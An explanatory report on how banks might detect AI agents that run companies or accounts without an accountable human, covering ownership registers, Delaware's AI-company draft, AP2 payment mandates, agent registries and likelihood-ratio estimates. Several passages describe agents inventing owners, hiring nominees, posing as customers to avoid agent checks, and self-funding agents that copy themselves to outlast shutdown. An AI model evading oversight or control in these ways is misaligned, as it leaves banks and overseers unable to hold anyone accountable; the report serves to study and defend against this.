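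Identity verification should remove infants listed as owners. It will do less about an adult who controls a thousand companies on paper, because a nominee can verify her identity like anyone else. It also cannot identify an owner for the 335,000 companies that reported none. Many of them may have told the truth, since a company with five equal shareholders, for example, has nobody above the 25% threshold.

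### How a company could lose its last human

All these checks assume there is a human to find. In 2015 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how American law might allow a company without one. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, or owner. She adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which commits the company to follow a program's decisions. Then she resigns. If the company survives her departure, the program's decisions still bind it, and it can own property and make contracts although nobody owns it.

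It is unclear whether an LLC can survive without members. Under many state laws, an LLC dissolves after it has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule. Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* that this is a strained reading of the statutes, and that courts would be unlikely to read them as permitting permanently ownerless companies. Bayern defended his position in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). Arbel and colleagues summarize that paper as arguing that code can control a legal entity through private arrangements.

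In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's argument and expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime, where having nobody to punish helps most. He thought no single government could stop them, because companies can move easily between jurisdictions that compete for their registration fees. He also pointed out that governments, particularly in the United States, often do not know who controls the companies they register, so they could not tell which ones have no human controller. This point applies even if Bayern is wrong about the statutes.

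Opinion on the present law is divided. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) mentions a 2023 paper in *Science* which argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI from running a company. According to Government Technology, Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought that an AI probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, but that AI could be used to buy companies. The two views are compatible, since an agent that cannot form a company might still acquire one that a human has formed.

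The ACAMS article describes a hypothetical case in which this happens without anyone intending it. Someone asks an agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to sell shoes to test their appeal, so it needs a company. It invents a founder or buys a shelf company (one formed in advance for resale), then opens bank accounts remotely in invented names. Online registration already makes the first steps quick. According to the article, forming a company in Estonia takes under two hours.

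Bayern's memberless company may be less of a risk to a bank than an agent that lies. If such a company applied honestly, the bank would find no owner or manager and refuse it. An agent that wanted an account would do better to invent an owner or pay someone to pose as one. The legal dispute matters more later, when a court has to decide whether there is anybody to sue.

### Counting whoever benefits

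Andres Knobel, who researches beneficial ownership at the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns against financial secrecy, thinks the definition of an owner should change. In his view, someone who writes a company's trading program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls the company, because they fixed its decisions in advance. But if an AI makes decisions that even its developers cannot predict or explain, he thinks a founder who only paid for the service has no real influence, and the control test no longer identifies anyone.

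The ownership test may fail too. In Knobel's hardest case, a person asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to set up companies. The person has no shares in them and may not know they exist. Knobel would therefore count as a beneficial owner any human who benefits from the company, especially financially. He points to Colombia, whose definition already includes benefits such as the right to receive dividends. A register built on this idea would have to collect, in addition to a passport, information on the company's assets, bank accounts, dividends and other payments, so that officials could work out who gains from it.

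His argument rests on motive. As long as people use AI for their own advantage, someone will want the profit, even if he has kept his name off every document. This is a good reason to expect the test to expose hidden human controllers, but it applies poorly to an ownerless agent. If an agent spends all its income on computing power, no human receives a dividend, and only its suppliers gain, as they would from any customer.

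Looking for who benefits can also identify someone who has no say in what is done. Ana receives 18% of Alder's dividends and has never directed anything. The consultant who vanished still owns the fund that receives his agent's surplus, so the test would give the bank a name it already has. Knobel partly answers this, because he also wants to rethink limited liability so that at least one human who benefits from an AI-controlled company is liable for the harm it causes. Ana would then have a reason to find out what Alder does. But small investors put money into companies partly because they do not have to do that, and a rule covering everyone who benefits "in some way" would need a limit, which Knobel does not provide.

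In the ACAMS article, Knobel proposes a simpler safeguard. Every company would need at least one human whose existence an official or licensed professional has confirmed, preferably in person and in the country of registration. The check would be repeated whenever ownership changed, since otherwise an agent could avoid the check by buying a shelf company. That human would be liable if no other human was involved. Remote registration would stop until there was a reliable way to tell real video from generated video.

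This would catch an invented founder and an old trick in which company A owns company B and B owns A, so that no human appears in the chain of ownership. It would not catch an agent that hires a nominee, as the article acknowledges, although the nominee would charge more because she would be liable. It would also miss the consultant, who was a real person, would have appeared in person, and left without selling anything.

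### Companies that humans own and AI runs

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, as a source of both thin and thick identity. It could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued, with AI running its daily business. The law would require its owners to be identifiable humans. They would disclose their ownership when they formed the company, and a later sale would take effect only once publicly recorded, as with land.

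Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, which its owner would give to an AI manager. The manager could delegate limited powers to other agents. An act would count as the company's only if it carried the certificate, and the company could not disown a certified act by blaming a stray sub-agent. A bank that received an instruction with a valid certificate would know which company was responsible and could look up the owners.

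Arbel and colleagues would let these owners keep limited liability, partly because they doubt that punishing owners prevents unforeseeable harms and partly because they expect more people to adopt the form if it protects them. Courts could still reach an owner's other assets under existing doctrines, for example when the owner has left a company with too little capital. If owners proved to be escaping liability too easily, legislators could make their liability unlimited. Under the proposal, a bank could establish who the owner is but would learn less about whether the owner is paying attention, because the proposal is meant for agents that work without continuous oversight.

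Argentina and Delaware are considering laws along these lines. Javier Milei's government in Argentina has proposed a bill to replace the 1972 company law. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that the bill would introduce automated companies and decentralised autonomous organisations, which are associations that run on blockchain software. When the deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the bill in the Senate in June 2026, critics raised concerns about liability, state control and money laundering. Hadfield and colleagues describe the Argentine form as an A-corp. On that reading, the bill would keep a human owner but remove the human manager. *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026) reported on 11 August that the government's allies had revived the committee debate after a pause, and *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley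 de Sociedades* (La Prensa, 2026) reports that specialists took different positions there.

Delaware's proposal matters beyond the state because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there. Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported on 19 November that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. In October, James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that legal scholars have asked who would be liable for an agent's bad behaviour.

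The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC, managed by an AI agent that must document every action in a signed record. The company has exactly one member, which must supply enough capital at the start and add more when needed. A member that does so is not liable for the company's debts merely because it owns the company. It becomes liable if it uses the company for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or lets the company do business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. In Fortune (2026), the secretary of state and a co-author stressed that AICs would operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial that companies enter with a committee's permission.

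Several provisions match the conditions for an accountable principal. Applicants must swear that they are technically and operationally able to terminate the agent, and must describe the emergency measures they would use. They must accept the jurisdiction of Delaware's courts. The member may designate a "member representative", who must be a living human being, and the registered agent must hold that person's current contact details. Before dealing with another business, the AIC must disclose the member's name, contact details and registration number. The company dissolves by law if it ever has no member, which rules out Bayern's route.

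The draft is weaker on identifying who owns the member. The member of an AIC can in principle be a person, but only legal entities formed in Delaware can apply to the sandbox, so every AIC would begin with another company as its owner. The draft does not require that company to name the humans behind it, although the committee may ask for any information it wants. The public founding document can include only a short list of items, including the member's name, so it could not name those humans either. The state could share the application with other agencies and foreign regulators, but the draft gives banks no access to it.

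The representative does not fill this gap, because the draft does not require her to own anything or to be able to stop the agent. She may be an employee or a lawyer. The draft forbids one AIC from being the member of another, and a sale of the AIC itself takes effect only after a public filing. But if the member is an LLC and its owners sell it, the AIC still has the same member, so its founding document does not change. An AIC could perhaps even buy the LLC that owns it, which would recreate the circular ownership in which no human appears. The sandbox committee might notice, since participants must report to it and each test may last only 24 months. The weakness would matter more if Delaware made the form permanent without that supervision.

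Unlike Alder's bank, a bank that opened an account for an AIC could tell without a detector that software runs the company, because its name must include "AIC" or the full phrase. The bank would then trace the company's ownership up until it reached people, as it does for any other company.

### How much a missing owner tells a bank

For many lawful customers, the bank follows the chain of ownership and finds nobody at the end. Nobody owns a charity or a sports club. A pension fund or a cooperative may have thousands of members with tiny stakes, and a start-up can have six investors after two rounds of funding, none of them holding more than 25%. Other companies do have an owner above 25%, but the bank cannot consult the records of the company's home country, or the owner's papers are out of date.

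In 2018, 335,000 companies on Britain's register, about 8% of the total, declared no beneficial owner. This is a rough guide to how many companies have no owner a bank could verify. Some of the 335,000 were probably breaking the rules, so the share lawfully declaring none may have been lower, but a bank would also fail to verify some of the owners that other companies declared.

In this example, a bank finds no verifiable owner for 8% of accountable companies, and all the other inputs are assumptions. The bank has 10,000 company accounts, 10 of them unaccountable. It finds no verifiable owner for 6 of those 10, while the other 4 have supplied a nominee or a convincing invented owner. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 8%, or 7.5. The bank flags about 805 companies to catch 6, so roughly one flagged company in 134 is unaccountable. That is better than an automation marker in a market full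 of software, but if the bank closed all 805 accounts, most would belong to charities and family firms.

The bank can make the sign more reliable by asking why there is no owner. A charity can produce its founding deed and the names of its trustees. The bakery's cousins can produce a share register, and their manager can explain last week's payments. If the bank can confirm explanations from nine in ten of the accountable companies but from only 1 of the 6 unaccountable ones, about 80 accountable companies and 5 unaccountable ones remain unexplained. The likelihood ratio rises to about 63, and one in 17 of the remaining companies is unaccountable.

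It also helps to compare an account with others of the same kind. Almost every charity lacks an owner, so the absence of one has a likelihood ratio of about 1 among charities. One-person consultancies nearly always have an obvious owner. If only 0.5% of the accountable ones fail the check, compared with 60% of the unaccountable ones, the ratio is 120. Companies formed in the United States no longer have to appear in the federal ownership register, so an American bank can learn nothing about a domestic company from a missing entry there.

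A successful check is much weaker evidence than a failed one. In the first version of the example, 40% of the unaccountable companies and 92% of the others have a verified owner. A verified owner therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.43, which cuts the odds that a company is unaccountable by a little more than half. It would be even weaker evidence if agents learned what banks look for and arranged a name to give them. If only one unaccountable company in twenty lacked a verifiable owner, the likelihood ratio for a missing owner would fall to about 0.6, and a flag from the bank would be evidence that a company was honest.

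## Checking whom a declared AI agent acts for

An ownership search traces a customer back to the people behind it. If an AI agent makes the payments, a bank or shop can also ask for evidence that somebody authorised the agent. The payments industry calls such checks "know your agent". The most detailed schemes use a mandate, a verifiable record of what a principal has authorised an agent to do, within what limits and until when. It works like a power of attorney that a computer can check before allowing a payment.

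### A pair of shoes bought under a mandate

Google launched the *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* in September 2025. Working groups at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in online, are now taking over the specification. The documentation includes sample data for a purchase in which an agent buys a $199 pair of gold trainers while its user is away.

The user tells the agent what she wants, and the agent drafts two mandates. The checkout mandate limits what the agent may buy to one pair of a particular shoe from a particular shop. The payment mandate lets it spend up to $200, and only at that shop. AP2 calls both mandates "open" at this stage because they set conditions for a purchase that does not exist yet.

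The agent cannot approve the mandates it drafts, so it sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software without a language model. The screen shows the user the terms, confirms her identity, for example with a fingerprint, and signs the mandates with a secret key, after which she can leave. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this secret key made the signature and that nobody has changed the text since. The mandates also contain the agent's own public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the agent's secret key.

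The agent fills a cart at the shop, and the shop signs the items and the price. The agent then writes two "closed" mandates for this one purchase and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed checkout. If anyone changed the shoe or the price, the hash would no longer match. In the sample data, the agent's payment mandate comes 13 seconds after the user's.

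The AP2 specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides the checking among several parties. The credential provider, typically a digital wallet, checks the signatures on the payment mandates and confirms that the price and the shop are within the limits. It then releases a payment token for this purchase. The shop compares the checkout mandates with the cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. Both return signed receipts. The customer's bank approves the charge as it would any other card payment. Other parties may send the bank the payment mandate, but AP2 does not require them to, so a bank that wants to use mandates as evidence has to arrange to receive them.

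All these checks run in ordinary code because AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text such as a hidden message on a web page hijacks an agent. They treat every agent as a possible attacker. A hijacked agent could still make a poor purchase within the user's limits, but it could not spend $2,000.

*Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) quotes an April 2026 International Monetary Fund note on why AI agents are a poor fit for payment systems. An agent may answer the same prompt differently each time, while payment systems depend on predictable rules, legal certainty and clear accountability. AP2 makes payments more predictable by testing each one against fixed limits, however erratic the agent is. It does less for accountability, because card networks get a signed record of what each party saw but still have to decide who pays when a purchase goes wrong.

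### How permission ends

Besides limiting the price, a user can use AP2's standard terms to set a total budget, a list of permitted payees or cards, a range of dates, and how often the agent may pay. If a shop or wallet's software does not recognise a limit, the shop or wallet must treat that limit as violated.

The mandate for the trainers expires after an hour. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, but both the expiry date and the maximum number of repeat payments are optional. A user could therefore authorise a monthly payment with no end.

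Revocation is less developed. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates, but it has no standard procedure for cancelling a mandate and warning everyone who might accept it. Wallets and card networks may invalidate tokens they have issued, and the user can ask her bank to block the card. Otherwise she depends on the agent's app to stop using the mandate. This is odd because AP2 treats agents as possible attackers, although the provider could handle cancellation in a part of the app that has no language model.

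Expiry matters more than revocation for the consultant who vanished, because nobody is there to revoke anything. If his mandates last a month and renewing them requires his fingerprint, his agent loses its permission to pay within a month of his departure, even if nobody notices. But the credential used to sign new mandates can last much longer. In one of AP2's examples, it is valid for more than six years. An agent that could get past the fingerprint check could keep issuing itself one-hour mandates until the credential expired.

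A mandate is also limited to spending. The consultant's agent would need one to pay for its computing by card, but not to collect fees from subscribers. AP2 started with card payments, with bank transfers planned for later, so for now a bank may see no mandate when the agent moves its surplus into the fund.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key approved a particular text. To get from there to an accountable principal, the bank has to rely on other people's checks:

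| What the bank wants to know | What it has to rely on |
|---|---|
| The payment is within the signed limits | The signatures, and software that compares the payment with the limits |
| The agent is the one named in the mandate | The agent's signature, if nobody has copied its key |
| A person saw the terms and approved them | Whoever runs the screen, and the security of the user's device |
| That person is the customer on file | The identity check behind the credential |
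| That person understands the activity, can stop it and will bear the losses | Evidence from outside the mandate |

AP2 allows two ways of vouching for the user's approval. In one, an outside issuer such as a bank gives the user a credential, which she can use to authorise many agents. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows her the terms and signs the mandate with its own key. The open mandates for the trainers use the second method, so the shop has the provider's assurance that the user agreed, but no signature from her.

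A dishonest or careless provider could give that assurance when there is no user. AP2 requires providers to keep their signing key out of the agent's reach, because an agent able to use the key could approve its own mandates. Shops and wallets have to decide which providers to trust.

Several kinds of accounts without an accountable person behind them could also pass with a user credential. A nominee can use her own fingerprint to approve whatever the real controller wants. Someone can sign as an invented owner if the issuer accepted false documents. Proof that a credential holder is human would stop some invented owners, but not the nominee. The consultant's mandates remain valid after he leaves, until they expire.

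The mandate is still useful evidence because it shows what someone with access to the key agreed to, and when. This makes it harder for a principal to deny having authorised a payment. If the bank calls the manufacturer's treasurer about a transfer, he can point to the mandate that allowed it. A nominee who has signed a mandate to spend $50,000 a month on computing may find it harder to explain what the computing is for.

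### Visa's approved agents

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) addresses the narrower problem of how a shop can tell a legitimate shopping agent from a hostile bot. Visa keeps a directory of approved agents and their public keys. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and each signature is valid only for that site and page.

Cloudflare, which worked with Visa on the protocol, can check these signatures for shops that use its network. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, lists seven steps. Cloudflare confirms that the request has a signature, finds the agent's key in the directory, and checks that the signature has not expired. It also checks that the request's one-time code has not been used recently, which prevents an attacker from copying an old request and resending it. It then reads a tag that shows whether the request is for browsing or paying, reconstructs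 the signed text, and verifies the signature with the key.

None of the seven steps examines the consumer. Visa describes the signature as a way to verify that the agent has the user's permission, but the agent signs with its own key, so a shop that follows these steps is still relying on the agent's developer and on Visa's approval. If the consumer consents, the agent can also pass on information about her, such as an email address, a loyalty number or a reference to a card on file. In *From bot to buyer*, Visa's product chief, Forestell (2025), lists "Who is the consumer behind the agent?" among the questions the protocol answers, and explains this mainly as a way for shops to recognise customers and offer them a logged-in experience.

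A shop can accept this because a bank issued the card and identified the cardholder, but the bank cannot rely on the same reasoning. If a nominee opened the account, the agent will present a genuine card, the shop will accept it, and the bank will learn nothing beyond what is already in its file.

### Operators, principals and the first pilots

On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa (2026) announced that they had begun work on a shared know-your-agent framework. Ant International is the global payments arm of the Chinese company Ant Group. The three companies already have separate protocols and want to make it easier for agents to register across card networks and digital wallets. Each company would still verify agents and make decisions in its own way. The announcement contained no technical specification or timetable.

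The planned framework consists of shared security and behaviour requirements for agents, continuous monitoring of their transactions, and a link from each agent to "a validated operator, cardholder, or business / organization". The "or" would allow a link to the operator alone, and one operator may serve thousands of principals. The bank would then know whom to call when an agent misbehaves, but not whose money the agent is spending or whether that customer is still alive. The framework would help more if it required links to both the operator and the principal.

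In November, *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reported on two pilots. In the first, which is live, an agent pays approved invoices between two business payment platforms, BILL and Billtrust. Billtrust authenticates the agent with Visa's protocol, and BILL completes the payment.

The second case is closer to the manufacturer's treasury account. Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company, had an agent manage the euros in its account at Kinexys, J.P. Morgan's blockchain unit. The agent could request currency trades under a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. Kinexys verified the agent's identity and authority and compared each request with the mandate. Kinexys's own agent could then execute the trade, refuse it or refer it to a human. The companies have completed the first phase, in which one agent dealt with one other.

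Both pilots show that firms can connect a payment to a registered agent or a signed mandate. Neither tested whether the check would stop an ownerless agent, because the participating businesses already knew each other. Testing this would require applicants with invented owners, nominees and abandoned agents, like the false customers that Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent to company formation firms.

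### A registry with pseudonyms

Hadfield and colleagues describe a proposal that would make the link to a principal explicit. It came out of an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies, regulators and industry. An agent would register with an independent registry, which would tie it to a legal person and give it a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier, so two shops cannot compare records to follow the same customer. Like a licence plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but the registry can trace it to someone responsible.

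The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, naming the principal, setting out what the agent may do and who approved it, and listing the AI models and the provider behind it. Whoever deals with the agent could choose how much to check. A shop selling a $10 book might ignore the identifier or only confirm that it exists. A bank handling a large transfer might ask to see the agent's authority and the principal's name. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data in escrow and release it only through legal process if the agent had caused harm.

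The workshop's participants thought this could start without a new law or government body, because existing and proposed standards already cover much of what it needs. They also wanted identifiers to work for agents that last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and to keep track of agents that people copy, split or merge.

The proposal would supply information that an operator's name does not, but it has three weaknesses for a bank. A legal person can be a company, so the bank may trace an agent to Alder and still have to discover that nobody at Alder directs it. Escrow also works poorly for an ownerless agent that pays its bills on time, because the agent may never cause the kind of harm that would lead a court to release the name. The bank would therefore have to make access to the principal's identity a condition of opening the account. Finally, pairwise identifiers make it harder for banks to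 notice that one agent runs forty accounts at forty banks, though the registry might notice if the agent had registered only once.

A registry would also need an incentive to check its entries. If principals pay for registration and can choose among registries, the least demanding registry may attract the most business. British company records show what can happen when a register accepts names without verifying them.

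### What a missing credential is worth

If most lawful agents carried a credential such as a mandate or a registry identifier, a bank could treat its absence as a warning. How strong a warning depends on how many lawful agents have one. Suppose first that unaccountable agents never do. If *c* is the share of lawful agents with a credential, then

likelihood ratio of a missing credential = 1 / (1 − *c*).

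The table applies this to a bank that knows agents run a million of its accounts. In 100 of those accounts, the agent has no accountable human principal. All the figures are assumptions.

| Lawful agents with a credential | Lawful accounts without one | Likelihood ratio | Accounts without a credential for each unaccountable one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 800,000 | 1.25 | 8,000 |
| 50% | 500,000 | 2 | 5,000 |
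| 90% | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 101 |

If 20% of lawful agents have a credential, a missing one gives the bank almost no information. Even at 90%, it is about as informative as the failed ownership search, which had a ratio of 7.5. Most of the gain comes when the last few lawful agents adopt a credential, so small shortfalls near full adoption lower the ratio sharply. If 98% of lawful agents have one instead of 99%, the ratio is 50 instead of 100. If a fault in the key directory makes one in twenty valid credentials fail on a given day, a ratio of 100 drops to about 17.

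The assumption that unaccountable agents never carry a credential is also generous. It holds for an agent that opened its own account and has nobody to vouch for it, but not for the consultant's agent before its mandate expires. Nominees, hidden controllers and some invented owners can also obtain credentials. If a share *q* of unaccountable agents has a credential, the ratio becomes (1 − *q*) / (1 − *c*). With 99% adoption among lawful agents, the ratio is 50 if half of the unaccountable agents have a credential and 10 if 90% do. If 20% of lawful agents and 50% of unaccountable ones have a credential, the ratio is about 0.6, so an agent without a credential is less suspect than one with a credential.

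That last case could occur early on, while shops still accept unregistered shopping assistants. An ordinary customer then has little reason to register hers, while someone who expects the bank to be suspicious has a stronger reason to register.

### Agents that use the customer's own session

The table also applies only if the bank knows it is dealing with an agent. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) argues that organisations cannot count on this. Some agents sign their requests, but those that work in the customer's own browser or phone app can pass for the customer. A bank does not expect an agent credential from a customer logged in to her own account, so it will not notice that one is missing.

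Loosemore writes that know your agent is "not a detector" and divides it into two parts. If an agent presents evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the organisation checks the evidence and keeps a record. The organisation also limits important actions, whether or not it has detected an agent, through measures such as a spending cap, a fresh request for confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action. He adds that a valid login is evidence of control over the account but does not prove that a human acted.

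His briefing is an informed opinion and does not measure how many agents go undeclared, but the argument is sound, and the incentives strengthen it. One of his checks for declared agents is "No signature, no entry". An ownerless agent that cannot get a signature can avoid this check by logging in as a customer. The stricter a bank is with declared agents, the more reason such an agent has to stay undeclared.

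A detector can recover part of what the bank loses. In the earlier market, where half of the lawful accounts were automated, a flag had a likelihood ratio of only about 2. Suppose that 99% of the lawful automated accounts carry a credential and that ownerless agents carry none. A missing credential alone also has a ratio of about 2, because people who make their own payments have no credential either. But checking for both signs excludes most lawful accounts, since nearly all the automated ones carry a credential and the detector flags few of the people. Only about 1% of lawful accounts are both flagged and without a credential, compared with 95% of ownerless agents, so the two signs together have a ratio of about 97.

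This result depends on whether lawful agents that work inside customers' browsers also carry credentials. If only half of the lawful automated accounts had credentials, the combined ratio would be about 4. If adoption stayed at 99% but ownerless agents imitated people well enough that the detector caught only 20% of them, the ratio would be about 20, and the bank would miss 80 of the 100.

### Privacy and exclusion

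An agent's mandates can reveal what its user wants, what she would pay and where she shops. AP2 limits this by showing each party only what it needs. The shop gets the list of items but not the full card details, and the wallet gets the price and the payee but not the list of items. If the user has approved five shops, the agent reveals only the one it is buying from. The two mandates share a code, so an investigator can match them in a dispute.

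The bank needs little new information to do this. It needs the principal's name, the limits of the agent's authority and a way to reach someone, and it already asks its own customers for most of this. It does not need to know which shoes the customer bought. A central registry is a greater risk to privacy. If it answered queries about every purchase, its operator could learn which shops each person's agents use, even if the shops never learned the person's name. Hadfield and colleagues want strict rules on what such a system collects and who may use it. It would also help if the agent carried signed proof that shops could check without contacting the registry, though those shops might not learn that a credential had been cancelled.

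Exclusion is harder to fix. When agent providers vouch for their users, every shop and wallet has to decide which providers to trust, and most will probably start with the largest. A customer who runs open-source software on her own computer may have no provider to vouch for her. With Visa's protocol, a single company approves the agents. Some people also cannot use the required phone or fingerprint check, and others rely on a carer who acts for them.

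AP2's user credentials would reduce this problem, because one credential from a bank can authorise any agent the customer chooses. A bank that issued them would also know which identity check each one was based on, and could require customers to renew them every year instead of every six years.

Agent credentials are still at an early stage, so refusing agents without them would turn away many lawful customers and give the bank very little information. The bank could encourage adoption by offering customers whose agents have them an advantage, such as fewer interrupted payments. Even at 99% adoption, refusing the rest would exclude about 100 lawful customers for every unaccountable account. Many of these customers would have home-made software or no suitable phone, and the bank could ask them who set up the agent and how to reach that person.

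## Checking whether a human still controls the account

A mandate is evidence that somebody gave permission on a particular day. The bank also needs to know whether that person still controls the account, and it can start with the account's history. If no human intervenes for months, there may be no human left in control. A lack of intervention is a better sign of this than automation, because intervening is something an accountable principal does and an abandoned agent does not. However, many lawful owners also leave their accounts alone.

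### Traces an owner leaves

An owner who pays attention to her account makes changes, such as raising a limit, dropping a supplier or telling the software to stop buying a fund. She answers when the bank asks about an odd payment, and she disputes charges she doesn't recognise. After a large loss she usually does something, even if she only calls to complain. She or her accountant files a tax return every year. The bank doesn't see the return, but it may see the tax payment. Sooner or later she also takes money out and spends it on herself.

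American states have official lists of actions that show an owner is still in touch with an account, because banks there must hand over abandoned property to the state. *Apparent Owner Interest*, an Illinois General Assembly rule last amended in 2024, includes calling or writing to the bank, logging in, editing the account profile, trading and voting a proxy. Setting up an automatic payment also counts, but the payments that follow do not, and neither does automatic portfolio rebalancing. The bank also cannot infer anything from its letters not being returned.

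An AI agent with the customer's password could produce most of these traces, including logins, profile edits and polite emails to the bank. The bank should therefore give more weight to acts that go against what the software was doing. If an owner cancels an order that her agent has just placed, or halves its budget after a bad month, she has shown that she watches the agent and can overrule it. An agent could fake such a correction, but only if its instructions or its own planning led it to imitate an owner. Personal spending, such as a payment to a dentist, is also informative because an agent has no such needs.

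### What a year of silence is worth

There are no published figures on how often lawful owners leave these traces, so this example assumes a rate. Suppose every owner acts at random times, averaging six acts a year. The chance that an owner does nothing for a whole year is then *e*⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. Under this assumption alone, a year without activity would be a very strong sign of an absent owner.

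But some lawful owners never act. A landlord's account may receive rent and pay a mortgage for a decade without needing attention, and a well-configured treasury program may need none either. If 5% of lawful owners are like this, the share of lawful accounts that stay silent for a year is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0025 ≈ 5.2%.

Even if every ownerless agent's account is silent, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100 divided by 5.2, or about 19. If ownerless agents ran 10 of a firm's 10,000 accounts, the bank would find about 533 silent accounts, and one in 53 would belong to an ownerless agent.

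Watching for longer helps at first and then stops helping:

| Months without a trace | Lawful accounts that are silent | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 3.8 |
| 6 | 9.7% | 10 |
| 12 | 5.2% | 19 |
| 24 | 5.0% | 20 |

After a year, nearly all the silent lawful accounts belong to owners who never act, and waiting longer cannot distinguish these accounts from those run by ownerless agents. The share of such owners therefore limits how high the ratio can go. If the share were 1%, the ratio for a silent year could be as high as 80, but at 10% it would stay below 10. A bank can estimate the share from its own records, separately for each kind of account, because a silent year is little evidence of a missing owner for a savings account and stronger evidence for a consultancy that sends invoices every week.

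The calculation overstates the ratio in two ways. First, it ignores that owners act at different rates. Suppose half of those who act do so eleven times a year and the other half only once. The average is still six, but more than a third of the second group will be silent in any given year. That makes about 22% of lawful accounts silent and lowers the highest possible ratio to about 4.4. Second, the calculation assumes that ownerless agents never leave anything that looks like an owner's trace. If half of them do, the ratio of 19 drops to about 10.

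Waiting for a full year of silence also delays detection. The consultant who stopped answering messages last winter may have changed his agent's instructions in the autumn, so his account would not have been silent for a year until the following autumn.

### Agents that pay their own way

An agent with no owner can keep its account active only if it can pay for its own operation. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without ongoing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time human oversight, funds itself, can move or copy itself to other machines, and can change its methods when conditions change.

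They describe four levels on the way there, each adding to the one before:

| Level | What the agent can do | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with tools, at a sponsor's expense | The sponsor ends the program or revokes its credentials |
| 2 | Hold money and earn enough to cover its costs | Someone shuts down the host or account it depends on |
| 3 | Set up copies of itself on new machines | Others remove copies faster than it makes them |
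| 4 | Rewrite its own strategies, tools and code | Others must remove copies while it adapts to their countermeasures |

The threshold for the second level is that expected revenue covers operating cost over some period, such as a week:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*(inference) + *C*(tools) + *C*(cloud) + *C*(transactions) + *C*(retries).

Inference costs are the costs of running the AI model, and retry costs are money spent on failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model whose maker reports operating costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and those costs would clear the threshold by about $32 a week. Nobody has shown that one agent can achieve both. The sums are small enough that a bank would hardly notice them.

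In a 2025 test that Qu and colleagues cite, the best agents completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved since, and an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow line of work. The consultant's agent has reached the second level, but a bank can still stop it by freezing the account. At the third level, the agent would lose its balance at that bank if the account were frozen, but copies with crypto wallets elsewhere would keep running.

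A self-sovereign agent can have an accountable principal. Someone may set up an agent that pays its own bills, watch it closely and collect the profit. Conversely, an ownerless agent at the first level can run for months on computing that its former owner paid for in advance. Some people want agents without owners. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own crypto wallets and identities independent of any human operator, so that they can trade as "economic peers" of humans. The absence of human intervention would be part of such an agent's design, so it would not mean that an owner had disappeared.

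### Whether any human benefits

If an agent earns more than it spends, the surplus has to go somewhere. It can stay in the account as reserves, pay for expansion, or go to a human. Rearranging this gives the bank a quantity it can partly observe:

money to humans = revenue − operating costs − growth in reserves − spending on expansion.

"Money to humans" here means money that people take for their own benefit. It excludes wages and suppliers' bills, which are operating costs. If an account is profitable for years and this amount stays at zero, nobody seems to be collecting the profit. Knobel proposed using benefit to find a hidden owner, whereas here the lack of any beneficiary is a sign that there may be no owner.

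Whether the test works depends on who keeps the agent's earnings. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements between a developer and the copies of an agent. In the first, each copy has its own wallet and keeps everything, so the developer has neither control nor profit. In the second, all copies share a wallet that the developer set up, and the developer can take the profit or stop the copies by withdrawing the funds. In the third, each copy has a private wallet and, once its balance exceeds a threshold, passes part of the surplus to a wallet shared with the developer.

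Suppose an agent earns $1,200 a month and spends $900. With its own wallet, it adds $300 a month to its reserves indefinitely. With a shared wallet, the developer can withdraw the $300 whenever she likes. Under the tax arrangement with a $2,000 threshold, the agent sends her nothing for the first six months. A bank that looked only at payments from those six months could not distinguish this agent from one that keeps everything.

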